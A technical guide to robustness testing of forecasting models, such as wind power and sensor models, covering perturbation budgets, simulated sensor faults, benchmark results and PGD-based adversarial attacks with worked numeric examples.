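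Published instrument tolerances can help check whether a perturbation budget is realistic. According to Meteotronics' *WMO Standards for Automatic Weather Stations*, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) specifies a wind speed uncertainty of 0.5 m/s below 5 m/s and 10% above that. At 12 m/s, the uncertainty is 1.2 m/s, more than twice the wind study's budget of 0.5 m/s, and wind forecasts are usually less accurate than good instruments. Because the study's budget is modest, a model that fails the test has a serious weakness, but passing doesn't rule out attacks that use larger perturbations within the range of ordinary forecast error.

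The 0.25% noise cap in the GenCast study combines one satellite's estimated influence with natural variation. Imgrund and colleagues measured that variation by running GenCast one step ahead and calculating the typical difference between its predictions and the final estimates for each variable, averaged over the globe.

This kind of budget limits the standard deviation of the changes across the whole grid, so it does not directly limit the change at any one point. With 65,160 grid points, an attacker could in principle use the whole budget on one of them. That point could then change by about √65,160, or 255, times the nominal amount, which is 64% of the typical difference. An L-infinity budget of 0.25% would rule this out, so the two kinds of budget are not comparable by their numbers alone.

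### What the input checks let through

If an input combines several sources, the share an attacker controls limits the damage. Suppose a wind farm averages the readings of ten anemometers and an attacker controls one. Falsifying that reading by 20 m/s moves the average by 2 m/s. The median would usually move much less, because it depends only on the middle readings.

Automatic quality checks could well miss a false wind speed reading that is off by 20 m/s. In *Guidelines on Quality Control Procedures for Data from Automatic Weather Stations*, Zahumenský (2004) proposed to a WMO expert team that two-minute average wind speeds should fall between 0 and 75 m/s and change by no more than 20 m/s from the previous value. That limit on change is forty times the budget in the wind study. A false jump from 4 to 14 m/s is only half the limit, but it would take many turbines from near idling to full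 power.

Such limits are loose because, according to U.S. IOOS, operators have to allow for fast-moving fronts and tropical cyclones. Tighter limits would discard true readings in the weather that matters most. The manual lets operators choose their own thresholds, so the tester should get the actual ones from the operator's software and test values just inside them. An attacker may also know the thresholds, because the manual asks operators to publish them for data users.

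The tester should also find out which checks actually run. Comparison with neighbouring stations would be one of the best ways to expose a single false sensor, but it is in the lowest of the manual's three priority groups, and Zahumenský leaves it out of scope. A budget based on the checks is an upper limit on tampering that happens before they run, but it does not restrict an intruder who can write to the database afterwards.

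### Limiting how many readings change

An attacker may be able to alter only part of a time series. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready*, tested large pretrained forecasting models with a budget that combines the L0 and L-infinity measures. For an input of L time steps, it allows every perturbation δ that meets two conditions:

‖δ‖₀ ≤ rL and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

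The attacker may change at most a fraction r of the time steps, each by at most ε. For example, if the input is eight hourly wind speeds, with r = 0.25 and ε = 0.5 m/s, the attacker can change two of the speeds by up to 0.5 m/s each.

| Change to the eight hours (m/s) | Within the budget? |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, −0.4 | Yes |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.6 | No, one change is too large |
| 0.1 in every hour | No, too many hours change |

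A tester can try all 28 ways to pick two hours out of eight. Zhang and colleagues used inputs with 128 steps, and there are about 10³⁰ ways to pick a quarter of those. They therefore changed the most recent steps by default, because the models were usually most sensitive there. This shortcut can miss weak points, since one of the models, Moirai, was also consistently sensitive at other specific positions.

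A budget set as a fixed fraction of the input steps allows more changes as the input gets longer. When the researchers lengthened the input from 128 to 512 steps with r at 0.5, the error under a PGD attack grew more than sevenfold, but the number of steps open to attack had also risen from 64 to 256. If, based on the inventory, an intruder would probably have about six hours before someone noticed, the budget should allow changes to six hourly readings, whatever the input's length.

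A budget can also limit how often the attacker acts. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) attacked electricity demand forecasts at selected moments as the data arrived. They report that attacking fewer than 10% of time steps made errors up to 2.42 times as high. They calculated the error only over the attacked steps, so the rise over the whole period would be smaller. But if an acceptance limit applies to every prediction, the errors at the attacked steps are the relevant ones.

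### Separate budgets, linked inputs and slow drift

A single perturbation limit rarely suits every input. Wong and colleagues assumed noise of 1% on the first engine sensor and 0.1% on the second, so any shared limit would have exceeded the second sensor's noise level or fallen short of the first's. Giving each input i its own limit, εᵢ, solves this. Attack software that accepts only one ε will still work if the tester first divides each input by its limit and then sets ε to 1.

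Separate limits on each input can allow impossible combinations. For example, if the air temperature is 10°C, the dew point is 9°C, and each can change by 2°C, an attack could produce air at 8°C with a dew point of 11°C, although the dew point cannot be above the air temperature. Zahumenský lists this rule among the proposed checks, along with a rule that a gust cannot be slower than the average wind. If the operator's software enforces such a rule, the budget should include it, because the system would reject data that break it. Otherwise, the impossible combination would reach the model and belongs in the test.

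Inputs are also linked across time. A forecasting model usually reads a window of recent values that moves forward one step at a time, so with a 96-step window each reading appears in 96 successive inputs. An attack that treats every input separately can give that one reading 96 different false values. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, require an attack to change a reading by the same amount in every input that contains it, since a stored reading has only one value. They adapted standard attacks to this rule by picking one of the conflicting changes at random. On data from electricity transformers, PGD adapted this way raised the mean squared error by 4.6% on average, while an attack designed around the rule raised it by 10.9%. The attack should therefore follow the rule from the start, or the test will understate the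 danger. The rule is too strict for weather forecasts, because the supplier reissues them several times a day and the predicted wind for 3 p.m. can legitimately change each time.

Slow drift needs its own allowance. If an anemometer drifts by 0.1 m/s a month and a technician recalibrates it once a year, it is off by 1.2 m/s by the end of the year, but the error is almost constant within any 12-hour input. The tester should allow a shared offset of up to 1.2 m/s on all of that sensor's readings, on top of the noise budget. Raising the noise budget to 1.2 m/s would also allow rapid zigzags that a drifting sensor does not produce.

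An attacker can imitate drift by adding another 0.01 m/s to the reading every minute. Each step is far below the proposed 20 m/s limit, but the total shift reaches 0.6 m/s in an hour and 14.4 m/s in a day. According to U.S. IOOS, checks cannot detect gradual drift in real time, and finding it requires a later comparison with other observations. The size of the allowance therefore depends on how often someone makes that comparison.

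### Converting between model units and physical units

Developers usually rescale inputs before training, and attack software normally works in the rescaled units. The most common method, standardisation, subtracts the mean of the training data and divides by its standard deviation σ. To convert a budget back, multiply by σ:

change in physical units = ε × σ

In the wind study, ε was 0.15 and the physical change about 0.5 m/s, so σ was about 3.3 m/s. But Heinrich and colleagues standardised each wind farm separately, as well as each of the eight periods in the German data, so the same ε can mean different changes in wind speed. An ε of 0.15 is a change of 0.38 m/s at a sheltered site with a σ of 2.5 m/s and 0.6 m/s at an exposed site with a σ of 4 m/s. It is better to fix the budget in physical units and calculate ε for each site. Retraining on new data also changes σ, so the tester has to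 recalculate ε each time.

For inputs scaled to the range 0 to 1, the tester multiplies ε by the difference between the largest and smallest values used in the scaling.

The budget should also state where on the data path it applies. Heinrich and colleagues calculated wind speed from the east-west wind u and the north-south wind v, as √(u² + v²), and limited the change in the calculated speed. An attacker who could change u and v by 0.5 m/s each before that calculation could change the speed by up to 0.7 m/s.

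Published budgets can also have unit problems. Zhang and colleagues multiplied their ε by the variance of the input so that it would suit series of different scales. But variance has squared units, so the strength of the attack depends on the units of the data. If wind speeds have a standard deviation of 3 m/s, their variance is 9, and an ε of 0.25 allows changes of 2.25 m/s. If the same data are in km/h, the standard deviation is 10.8, the variance is 116.6, and the same ε allows changes of 29.2 km/h, or 8.1 m/s, which is 3.6 times as large.

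The formula also gives widely spread series larger budgets relative to their own variation. With an ε of 0.25, a series with a standard deviation of 0.1 can change by 2.5% of that standard deviation, and one with a standard deviation of 10 by 250%. This makes comparisons between data sets unreliable, a problem that multiplying ε by the standard deviation would have avoided. For the model TimesFM, the average increase in error under PGD ranged from about 15 times the clean error on one data set to about 49 times on solar power data. Some of that gap may come from the budgets, so it does not show that solar forecasts are more vulnerable. Comparisons between models on the same data set remain fair, because every model faces the same budget.

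### Testing a range of budgets

Every method of deriving a budget involves estimates, so a result at a single budget may not hold if the estimate is off. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares two image classifiers with the same structure but different training. Both classified about 75% of attacked images correctly at the smallest of seven budgets, so testing there alone would have shown no real difference between them, but at the largest budget one classified 56% correctly and the other 5%.

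The tester should therefore run the same attack over a range of budgets and report where the model first exceeds the acceptance limit. The range should start below the sensor noise and end above the largest change that the input checks would plausibly let through. Since the range can span several orders of magnitude, it makes sense to increase the budget by a constant factor, as Imgrund and colleagues did between 0.02% and 0.25%. The next table shows a shorter sweep for an invented wind power forecast with an acceptance limit of 15% of installed capacity.

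| Budget (m/s) | Error a perfect model could make (%) | Worst error found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 36 |

The model breaches the limit at a perturbation between 0.25 and 0.5 m/s, and a few more runs would narrow this range. A perfect model would breach it at 0.75 m/s, so there is room for improvement. The WMO figures give 0.5 m/s as the normal uncertainty for an instrument in light wind, so errors of ordinary size could breach the limit if they fell in the worst pattern.

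The first row matters because the error there comes from the model alone. Su and colleagues set two error thresholds and count an attack as successful only if the error is acceptable without the attack and unacceptable with it. Without the first condition, a forecast that was already wrong would count as a successful attack.

The crossing found this way is probably too high, because a computed attack may miss the worst perturbation. The sweep can reveal some of these misses. A larger budget includes every perturbation in a smaller one, so the true worst error can never fall as the budget grows. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks models that read scanned ballots, one classifier got no attacked images right at a budget of 64/255 but 45% right at 255/255, because the attack failed at the larger budget. If the measured error falls as the budget grows, the tester should fix the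 attack before trusting the rest of the curve.

Some studies reduce the curve to a single score. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), on choosing good settings when an attacker can disturb them, adds up the shortfall below a fixed target over all budgets. The equivalent here is the area between the error curve and the acceptance limit. This area helps compare two models whose errors cross the limit at about the same budget, but it should not replace the crossing point, because a small breach at a tiny budget can matter more than a large one at an unlikely budget.

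### Common mistakes

The best-known borrowed budget is 8/255, which *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes as common in tests on natural images. Pixels usually have brightness levels from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each pixel change by up to 8 levels. It suits images because people barely notice changes that small. On the scanned ballots in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, changes of up to 8/255 were imperceptible, and changes of 16/255 or more were noticeable.

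Nobody inspects a sensor feed by eye in this way, and the size of the change that 8/255 represents depends on how the inputs are scaled. If wind speeds are scaled from a range of 0 to 75 m/s to between 0 and 1, 8/255 is 2.4 m/s, which is large enough to change the true power output substantially. With the standardised wind speeds in the wind study, it is about 0.1 m/s, which is well within instrument error.

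Other mistakes are easier to overlook:

- Copying the budget from earlier papers on the same kind of system. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this openly so that its results are comparable with previous ones. That is a good reason in research, but it has no bearing on what could happen to a particular plant's sensors.
- Choosing the budget for its effect, as the designers of the power grid benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 did. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* likewise uses its largest budget for the main results because the difference between the two kinds of training is clearest there.
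- Using a percentage of the reading when the zero point is arbitrary. Su and colleagues allow each value to change by 10%. For a temperature of 20°C that is 2°C, but the same temperature is 293 kelvin, which allows a change of 29 degrees. At 0°C the budget allows no change at all.

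## Testing with sensor faults and random noise

Testing should start with sensor faults because almost any system that stays in service long enough will have them, even if nobody attacks it. They are also easy to simulate and take little computation. The tester needs recorded data and the finished model but not its gradients, and each trial is one ordinary prediction on altered input. Windmann and colleagues used about 624 hours of GPU time to train models for SensorFault-Bench and at least 17 hours to test the selected ones.

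### Eight faults and how to inject them

The tester alters a stretch of recorded input as a fault would have done and runs the model on both the original and the altered version. A fault changes only the reading, so the tester compares both predictions with the same recorded outcome, and any rise in error comes from the fault.

Windmann and colleagues use eight faults in three families. Value faults change the size of the readings, timing faults put readings at the wrong times, and availability faults remove information. The table lists the faults, with strengths in standard deviations (σ) of each input. The figures in m/s are based on a σ of 3.3 m/s, as in the wind power study by Heinrich and colleagues.

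| Family | Fault | Effect on the readings | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Drift | A constant offset throughout the input | 0.75σ (2.5 m/s) |
| Value | Attenuation | Swings around the average shrink | To 25% of their size |
| Value | Noise | A separate random error on every reading | Standard deviation of 1σ (3.3 m/s) |
| Value | Spike | One false jump per sensor | 7.5σ (25 m/s) |
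| Timing | Time stretch | Half the input runs too slowly | 5 times too slow |
| Timing | Time compression | Half the input runs too fast, then may hold the last value | 10 times too fast |
| Availability | Stuck sensor | A sensor repeats its last good reading | 95 of 96 hours |
| Availability | Missing data | All sensors drop out together | 48 of 96 hours |

The constant offset represents slow drift. A timing fault might, for example, make the signal run at half speed, so that the readings 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 become 10, 15, 20, 25, 30.

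The benchmark fills gaps by repeating the last valid value, as live systems often do, so its models receive no sign that data are missing. A tester copying these faults should use the plant's own gap-filling software, because that software determines what the model receives.

The benchmark also applies faults after standardising the data, which changes the effect of attenuation. Multiplying a standardised reading by 0.25 pulls it towards the training average rather than zero. If the average wind speed is 8 m/s, a true speed of 16 m/s becomes 10 m/s, whereas a real sensor that showed only a quarter of the wind speed would read 4 m/s. Injecting such errors in physical units, before scaling, is safer.

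### The severity scale and the degradation ratio

A severity s between 0 and 1 sets the strength of each fault:

setting(s) = harmless setting + s × (strongest setting − harmless setting)

At a severity of 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5σ and a stuck sensor stays frozen for 48 of the 96 hours. For every fault except missing data, severity also sets how many sensors fail, from one to half of them. In the wind turbine data, with 65 inputs, 17 sensors fail at a severity of 0.5 and 33 at a severity of 1.

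For each fault, Windmann and colleagues drew 10,000 stretches of test data, gave each a random severity, and compared the mean squared error (MSE) with the clean one:

D = MSE with the fault / MSE on clean input

A D of 1 means the fault did no harm on average. A D of 2 means the MSE doubled, a 41% rise in RMSE. The main score is the largest D among the eight faults, reported beside the clean MSE and the MSE under that worst fault.

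D can mislead when read alone, because a low clean error can make a forecast look fragile. DLinear, a simple linear model, had a D of 1.77 when predicting an electricity transformer's oil temperature over the next 96 hours and 6.19 over the next 6 hours. The 6-hour forecast had the higher D because its clean MSE was only 0.018. Its MSE under the worst fault was 0.112, lower than the 96-hour forecast's 0.188. This is another reason to state the acceptance limit as an absolute error. Since D averages over all severities, the tester should also check the errors at the severe end.

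### Clean error and fault error in seven models

SensorFault-Bench covers air pollution in Beijing, the power of one wind turbine, readings from an electricity transformer, and road traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area. On the pollution and turbine data, the models predict one quantity for the next 6 hours. On the transformer and traffic data, they predict every input series for the next 96 hours. Five of the seven models are neural or linear forecasters that the researchers trained on each data set. The other two are a rule that repeats recent values and Chronos-2, a large pretrained model that they used without further training.

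For each data set, the next table shows the model with the lowest clean error, the model with the lowest error under its worst fault (if different), and Chronos-2. Errors are in standardised units.

| Data | Model | Clean MSE | Largest D | MSE under worst fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | GRU | 0.281 | 1.251 | 0.352 |
| Air pollution | Chronos-2 | 0.349 | 1.230 | 0.429 |
| Wind turbine | ModernTCN | 0.336 | 1.183 | 0.397 |
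| Wind turbine | GRU | 0.346 | 1.064 | 0.368 |
| Wind turbine | Chronos-2 | 0.401 | 1.160 | 0.466 |
| Transformer | PatchTST | 0.431 | 1.312 | 0.566 |
| Transformer | DLinear | 0.438 | 1.251 | 0.548 |
| Transformer | Chronos-2 | 0.496 | 1.448 | 0.718 |
| Road traffic | PatchTST | 0.453 | 1.676 | 0.759 |
| Road traffic | ModernTCN | 0.575 | 1.265 | 0.728 |
| Road traffic | Chronos-2 | 0.602 | 1.911 | 1.150 |

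The pollution data was the only dataset on which the same model had the lowest error with and without faults. On the other datasets, the margins between models are small and depend on how severe the faults are. When Windmann and colleagues gave more weight to mild faults, lowering the average severity from 1/2 to 1/3, ModernTCN narrowly overtook GRU on the turbine data and PatchTST overtook ModernTCN on the traffic data. With that weighting, the models with the lowest error on clean data also performed best under faults. An operator choosing between these models would need to know how severe the plant's faults are likely to be.

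Chronos-2 did poorly on every dataset. On the pollution data, its clean error was about the same as that of repeating the last value (0.353), and on the turbine data it was worse (0.401 against 0.389). On the transformer and traffic data, its clean error was respectable, but it had the largest D of all seven models, with stuck sensors as the worst fault. Windmann and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a model not trained on the task may struggle to tell a frozen sensor from a steady process. Other pretrained models could behave differently.

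The worst fault also depends on what the model predicts. When the models predicted all seven transformer readings, stuck sensors or missing data harmed the 96-hour forecasts most. When they predicted only the oil temperature from the same inputs, the worst fault for every model was noise or attenuation. Fault results for one model therefore may not hold for another that uses the same sensors.

Retraining a model can change the result. Three training runs of PatchTST on the pollution data gave clean errors of 0.338, 0.333 and 0.330, but the largest D was 1.376, 3.460 and 1.347. In the second run, the model had become very sensitive to spikes. Such a jump was unusual, since D varied by no more than 0.118 between runs for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and data set. However, the clean error did not reveal it, so the tester should use the exact trained version that will go into service.

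### Training methods that reduce the damage

Windmann and colleagues also tried seven methods for making models more robust. The table shows the average change in the largest D for five of them in the main training run. A negative number is an improvement.

| Method | Air pollution | Wind turbine | Transformer | Road traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | −0.136 | −0.059 | 0.000 | +0.023 |
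| Training on randomly altered inputs | −0.146 | −0.036 | −0.004 | +0.011 |
| Training on simulated faults | −0.039 | −0.019 | −0.001 | −0.025 |
| Averaging several models | +0.007 | −0.023 | −0.005 | −0.019 |
| Rescaling each input window (RevIN) | +0.053 | +0.110 | +0.124 | +0.267 |

Adversarial training helped in all three training runs on the pollution and turbine data, where value faults did the most damage. On the traffic data, where missing data and stuck sensors did the most damage, it slightly increased D in all three runs, probably because it prepares a model for small changes to each value, while a gap can replace two days of readings. In two of the traffic runs, the error under the worst fault fell slightly, but D still rose because the clean error fell by a larger proportion.

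The researchers trained on seven simulated fault types related to the eight test faults, which they left out of training to check whether the benefit carries over to new faults. The training helped in every run on the traffic data, but on the pollution and turbine data its average effect was helpful in some runs and harmful in others.

RevIN subtracts the average of each input window and divides by its standard deviation, so a sensor that is stuck or offset for the whole window can distort all the model's input from that sensor. RevIN raised D and the error under the worst fault on all four data sets in every run. But it lowered the clean error on the transformer and traffic data, so a developer looking only at clean error might well adopt it.

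None of the seven methods reduced D on every data set in every run. Averaging several models reduced error most consistently, but often by improving the clean forecasts. The choice of a defence also depends on the results of computed attacks, so at this stage the tester only needs to record which faults cause problems.

### Faults that happen together

SensorFault-Bench injects one fault at a time. Real faults can combine or share a cause. Windmann and colleagues cite a buoy whose low battery affected every temperature sensor at once. Their benchmark picks the affected sensors at random, so it would rarely reproduce that pattern.

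*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) tested 21 forecasting models on six data sets with more complicated faults. Some faults broke the usual relations between sensors, and others spread from one sensor to the rest of the system. Each fault was placed where the forecast was likely to depend most on the data, such as a change of trend or the peak of a cycle. The model with the second-lowest error on clean data performed worst under these faults. Pretrained models were the most accurate on clean data but also the most fragile, which fits the results for Chronos-2 on the traffic data.

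All the catastrophic failures came from faults that changed how the data arise, rather than only corrupting the readings. These failures are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues describe cascades in which a drifting sensor changes the true state of downstream equipment. The true outcome would then change too, but they still score the model against the undisturbed outcome, so part of the measured error may come from the scoring. Windmann and colleagues leave cascades out because the correct answer would have to come from a simulator.

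A tester can cover simple combinations of faults and conditions. The test should freeze all the sensors in one group of the input inventory together. If a feed often fails in storms, the test should combine a gap in that feed with high winds.

### Faults in virtual sensors

In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on virtual sensors, the kind of model Wong and colleagues built for fuel injection. Their nine data sets include heart rate from wrist sensors, battery charge, tyre temperature and the sideways speed of racing cars. They injected ten faults at 20 severities into one input at a time, with offsets of up to 3σ, four times the SensorFault-Bench maximum. The faults include saturation, in which a sensor cannot report values beyond a limit.

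The next table shows results for six of the nine models, averaged over the data sets. The last column is the average RMSE with faults divided by the clean RMSE. D uses squared errors, so a ratio of 1.28 corresponds to a D of roughly 1.6.

| Model | Clean error relative to the best model | Error with faults relative to own clean error |
|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 1.03 | 2.11 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 1.45 | 1.28 |
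| TST (a transformer network) | 1.33 | 1.72 |
| TST with PGD adversarial training | 1.76 | 1.25 |
| TST with random sensor dropout in training | 1.69 | 1.48 |
| TST pretrained to repair faulty inputs | 1.60 | 1.27 |

ModernTCN had the lowest clean error on six of the nine data sets but the largest relative increase under faults. On tyre temperature, its average error rose from 2.4 to 11.4, while always predicting the training average gives an error of about 8.3. XGBoost was robust without any special training. The effect of faults also varied greatly between systems, with most models staying within 1% of their clean error on the chemical plant data and every model at least doubling its error on the battery data.

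The heart rate results show again why the ratio cannot be the pass criterion. Adversarial training improved the transformer's ratio from 1.82 to 1.18, even though the model became less accurate both with and without faults. Its clean error nearly doubled, from 6.9 to 13.1 beats per minute, and its average error with faults rose from 12.5 to 15.4.

Averages can also hide a single dangerous sensor. XGBoost's average error on tyre temperature rose by only 19%, yet at the lowest severity, 0.05, at least one fault on one input made it no better than predicting the training average. That fault may not have been small, because Brandt and colleagues use severity to set the value at which a stuck sensor freezes, so a stuck sensor provides no information even at the lowest severity. The assessment should list the error for every combination of sensor and fault to show where a spare sensor would help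 most.

Some plants detect a faulty sensor and replace its readings with a fixed average. Brandt and colleagues simulated this with a perfect detector. The error of the transformer trained with sensor dropout rose by 3% on average, compared with 72% for the ordinary transformer and 36% for XGBoost. Detecting a fault therefore helps little if the model predicts poorly with the replacement value. The tester should test the model with the plant's actual replacement rule and with faults that the detector misses.

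### Using the plant's own fault records

The strengths in both benchmarks are standard settings, chosen to make models comparable. A 0.75σ offset may be impossible for one sensor and routine for another. Windmann and colleagues made the strongest settings, the number of affected sensors and the mix of severities adjustable in their published code, so a tester can replace them with values from the plant:

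1. Collect the fault episodes from maintenance logs, alarms and calibration reports. Record the sensor, the type of fault, and when it began and ended.
2. Estimate the size of each fault. A recalibration report gives the offset, timestamps give the length of a gap, and a neighbouring instrument can show how far a sensor was wrong.
3. Note which sensors failed together, and in what weather or operating state.
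4. Convert the sizes into the model's units, and draw the test faults from the recorded sizes and durations.
5. Extend the range beyond the largest recorded fault, and write down the reason for the margin.

The table shows the outcome for an invented wind farm whose model reads 96 hours of data.

| Fault | Strongest benchmark setting | Farm's records | Farm's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anemometer offset | 2.5 m/s | 0.2 to 1.1 m/s at ten recalibrations | Up to 1.5 m/s |
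| Gap in all data | 48 hours | 1 to 70 hours | Up to 90 hours |
| Sensors frozen together | Half of all sensors, chosen at random | All four on one mast, after icing | Each mast in turn |

For this farm, the benchmark would test offsets too severely and gaps too mildly, so the wrong model could score best. Testers can also use the records to calculate the expected error over a typical year, weighting each fault by the hours it lasts, and to check separately whether the largest single error exceeds the acceptance limit.

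Fault records are incomplete. A fault that happens once in ten years on average has an 82% chance of being absent from two years of records. Small faults that nobody noticed will be missing too. The tester should therefore keep every fault family in the test and use the standard settings where the plant has no records.

If the original faulty readings are still available, the tester should also run the model on them and compare its predictions with what actually happened. If a simulated fault of the same size causes much less error than the recorded one, the simulation is missing some feature of the real fault.

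### The repeated noise test

Random noise is the simplest fault to inject, but a single run is weak evidence because the result depends on the draw. For each of several hundred test inputs, the tester should generate perhaps 1,000 noisy copies at the noise level measured in the plant's sensors, and record the typical and the largest error. Repeating this at two and three times that level shows how quickly the error grows. The assessment should give the random seed so that others can reproduce the draws.

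Repeating the whole test with new seeds is also worthwhile. When Windmann and colleagues redrew their test data and faults four times, the largest D on the pollution data changed by 0.037 on average and by 0.106 at most. The most damaging fault also changed for some models. If the gap between a result and the acceptance limit is smaller than the result's variation between seeds, the tester needs more draws.

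If the simulated noise resembles real noise, the test gives a good estimate of the error that ordinary measurement noise will cause. It can also reveal weaknesses that other faults do not. Of the ten faults, noise was the most damaging to the transformer that Brandt and colleagues trained to tolerate missing sensors. It increased that model's error by a slightly larger percentage than the ordinary transformer's.

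A model that passes a noise test may still fail under other faults of the same size. Independent errors largely cancel, as in Ribeiro and Schön's example. If a model averages 96 hourly wind speeds, noise with a standard deviation of 1 m/s typically moves the average by 0.1 m/s, while a calibration error of 1 m/s moves it by the full 1 m/s. Finding the worst case still requires computed attacks, and any statistical guarantee from the noise test covers only the kind of noise the tester sampled.

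## Testing with computed attacks

A computed attack uses the model to choose which way to shift each input so that the effects on the output add up, instead of mostly cancelling as they do with random noise.

A simplified illustration shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a linear model gives each of n inputs the same weight w, and every input can change by up to ε. In the worst case, all the inputs move by ε in the same direction, which moves the output by

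worst case = n × ε × w

If the tester instead draws each change at random, evenly between −ε and ε, the output typically moves (by one standard deviation) by

typical noise = ε × w × √(n/3)

The ratio between them is √(3n), which is about 160 for a weather map with 8,500 cells and about 5 for eight readings. Heinrich and colleagues attacked two wind power models with inputs of roughly these sizes. One reads weather maps of Germany that are 100 by 85 cells, and the other reads eight hourly wind speeds for a single farm. They drew the noise 100 times and kept the worst draw, which would raise the noise figure in the illustration only about two and a half times.

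Real models are nonlinear and weight their inputs unequally. Unequal weights lower the ratio, down to about 1.7 for a linear model that relies on a single input. In the measured results, PGD still raised the error more than noise did. On the map model, the noise left the RMSE at about 5.2% of installed capacity, while PGD with the same budget raised it to 46.2%. On the farm model, noise raised the RMSE from 12.9% to 13.0%, and PGD raised it to 15.3%.

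The gap between random noise and computed attacks also appears in models with few inputs. In *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021) attacked a network that refines estimates of flight arrival times from data such as speed, distance and departure delay. When each input could change by 0.1 standard deviations, uniform noise raised the average error by 21%, while a computed attack more than tripled it. Unlike the attack, the noise also made some predictions more accurate.

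### Three goals and their formulas

Heinrich and colleagues write the attacker's three aims as optimisation problems. In the formulas below, f is the model, x the original input, y the true value, δ the perturbation and S the budget. L is a measure of error, such as the squared difference.

- Untargeted: find the δ in S that maximises L(f(x + δ), y).
- Semi-targeted: do the same, but with the output f(x + δ) between a lower bound a and an upper bound b.
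- Targeted: find the δ in S that minimises L(f(x + δ), y*), where y* is the output the attacker wants.

PGD starts from the original input, x₀ = x, and takes many small steps. For an untargeted attack, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Clip[ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y)) ]

The gradient ∇L shows how the error responds to each input. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every input moves up or down by the step size α. Clip then pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from where it started. A targeted attack steps the other way, towards a smaller distance from y*:

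xₜ₊₁ = Clip[ xₜ − α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y*)) ]

A semi-targeted attack uses the untargeted step with a penalty for leaving the range:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip[ xₜ + α · sign(∇( L(f(xₜ), y) − λ · R(f(xₜ)) )) ]

R measures how far the output lies outside the range from a to b and is zero inside it. Heinrich and colleagues set the penalty weight λ to 1,000, so that returning the output to the range almost always takes priority over increasing the error. They used 100 steps of size 2ε/100, which lets an input move from one end of its perturbation budget to the other.

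### One attack with numbers

Take an invented model that forecasts power, in percent of capacity, from the wind speeds v₁ and v₂ at two masts:

f(v₁, v₂) = v₁² − 3v₂

The masts report 8 and 7 m/s, so the forecast is 64 − 21 = 43. The true output is 40. Each wind speed may change by up to 0.5 m/s, and the step size is 0.2 m/s.

The forecast rises by 2v₁ = 16 points per m/s at the first mast and falls by 3 points per m/s at the second. The squared error is (43 − 40)² = 9, and its gradient is 2 × 3 × (16, −3) = (96, −18). An untargeted attack therefore raises v₁ and lowers v₂. After one step they are 8.2 and 6.8, and the forecast is 46.84. The third step would take them to 8.6 and 6.4, but clipping stops them at 8.5 and 6.5. The table shows the forecast after each step of this attack, of a semi-targeted attack that aims for the range 45 to 50, and of a targeted attack that aims for 35.

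| Step | Untargeted | Semi-targeted (45 to 50) | Targeted (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| 1 | 46.84 | 46.84 | 39.24 |
| 2 | 50.76 | 50.76 | 35.56 |
| 3 | 52.75 | 46.84 | 33.75 |
| 4 | 52.75 | 50.76 | 37.39 |

The untargeted attack settles at 52.75, the highest forecast this budget allows. The other two overshoot and then oscillate because every step has the same length. The targeted attack is closest to 35 after its second step, so a tester who looked only at the last step would underestimate the attack. The software should store the best perturbation found so far, and smaller steps would bring the output closer to the goal.

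A tester working with past data knows the true value, but someone attacking a live forecast of, say, tomorrow's wind doesn't know it yet. In their study of time-series foundation models, Zhang and colleagues therefore computed untargeted attacks by measuring error from the model's own clean prediction. PGD can fail with this reference if it starts from the unmodified input, because the prediction then equals the reference, the squared error and its gradient are both zero, and the input never changes. Starting from a small random perturbation avoids this.

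### Choosing harmful targets

In the example, the untargeted attack only pushed the forecast up, because the clean forecast was already slightly too high. Suppose the grid operator can handle a forecast up to 15 points too high but only 5 points too low. The model passes the untargeted attack, which ends 12.75 points too high, but fails a downward attack, which reaches 33.75, or 6.25 points too low. Every test should therefore include at least one attack in each direction.

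An untargeted attack may produce an absurd forecast that an operator would reject immediately. Heinrich and colleagues point out that the attacker cannot control how large the error becomes. A semi-targeted attack that stays within believable values may cause a smaller error but more harm.

The size of the error also doesn't reliably indicate how much damage it will cause. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility* (2022) used data from the Texas grid to estimate how attacks on demand forecasts change the cost of generation. With changes of 3%, the cost stayed about the same in most hours, rose sharply in a few and even fell in some. In *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), the attacker maximises the cost of running the grid instead of the forecast error. A tester can do the same with a working model of the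 surrounding system, but without one has to pick targets that are likely to be damaging.

Heinrich and colleagues used four target patterns: rising, falling, constant and zigzag power. The first three are realistic, and the zigzag shows how freely an attacker can shape the forecast. They also used four target ranges, each covering a quarter of installed capacity. Zhang and colleagues built targets from the clean forecast instead, with the formula

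target at step τ = a × clean forecast at step τ + c(τ)

The factor a stretches, shrinks or flips the forecast, and c(τ) adds an amount that can vary over time. When a is 0, the formula gives the fixed patterns. The table applies the formula to an invented four-hour forecast of 30, 40, 50 and 40% of capacity.

| Target | a | c(τ) | Target forecast | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 20τ | 20, 40, 60, 80 | The operator counts on power that never arrives |
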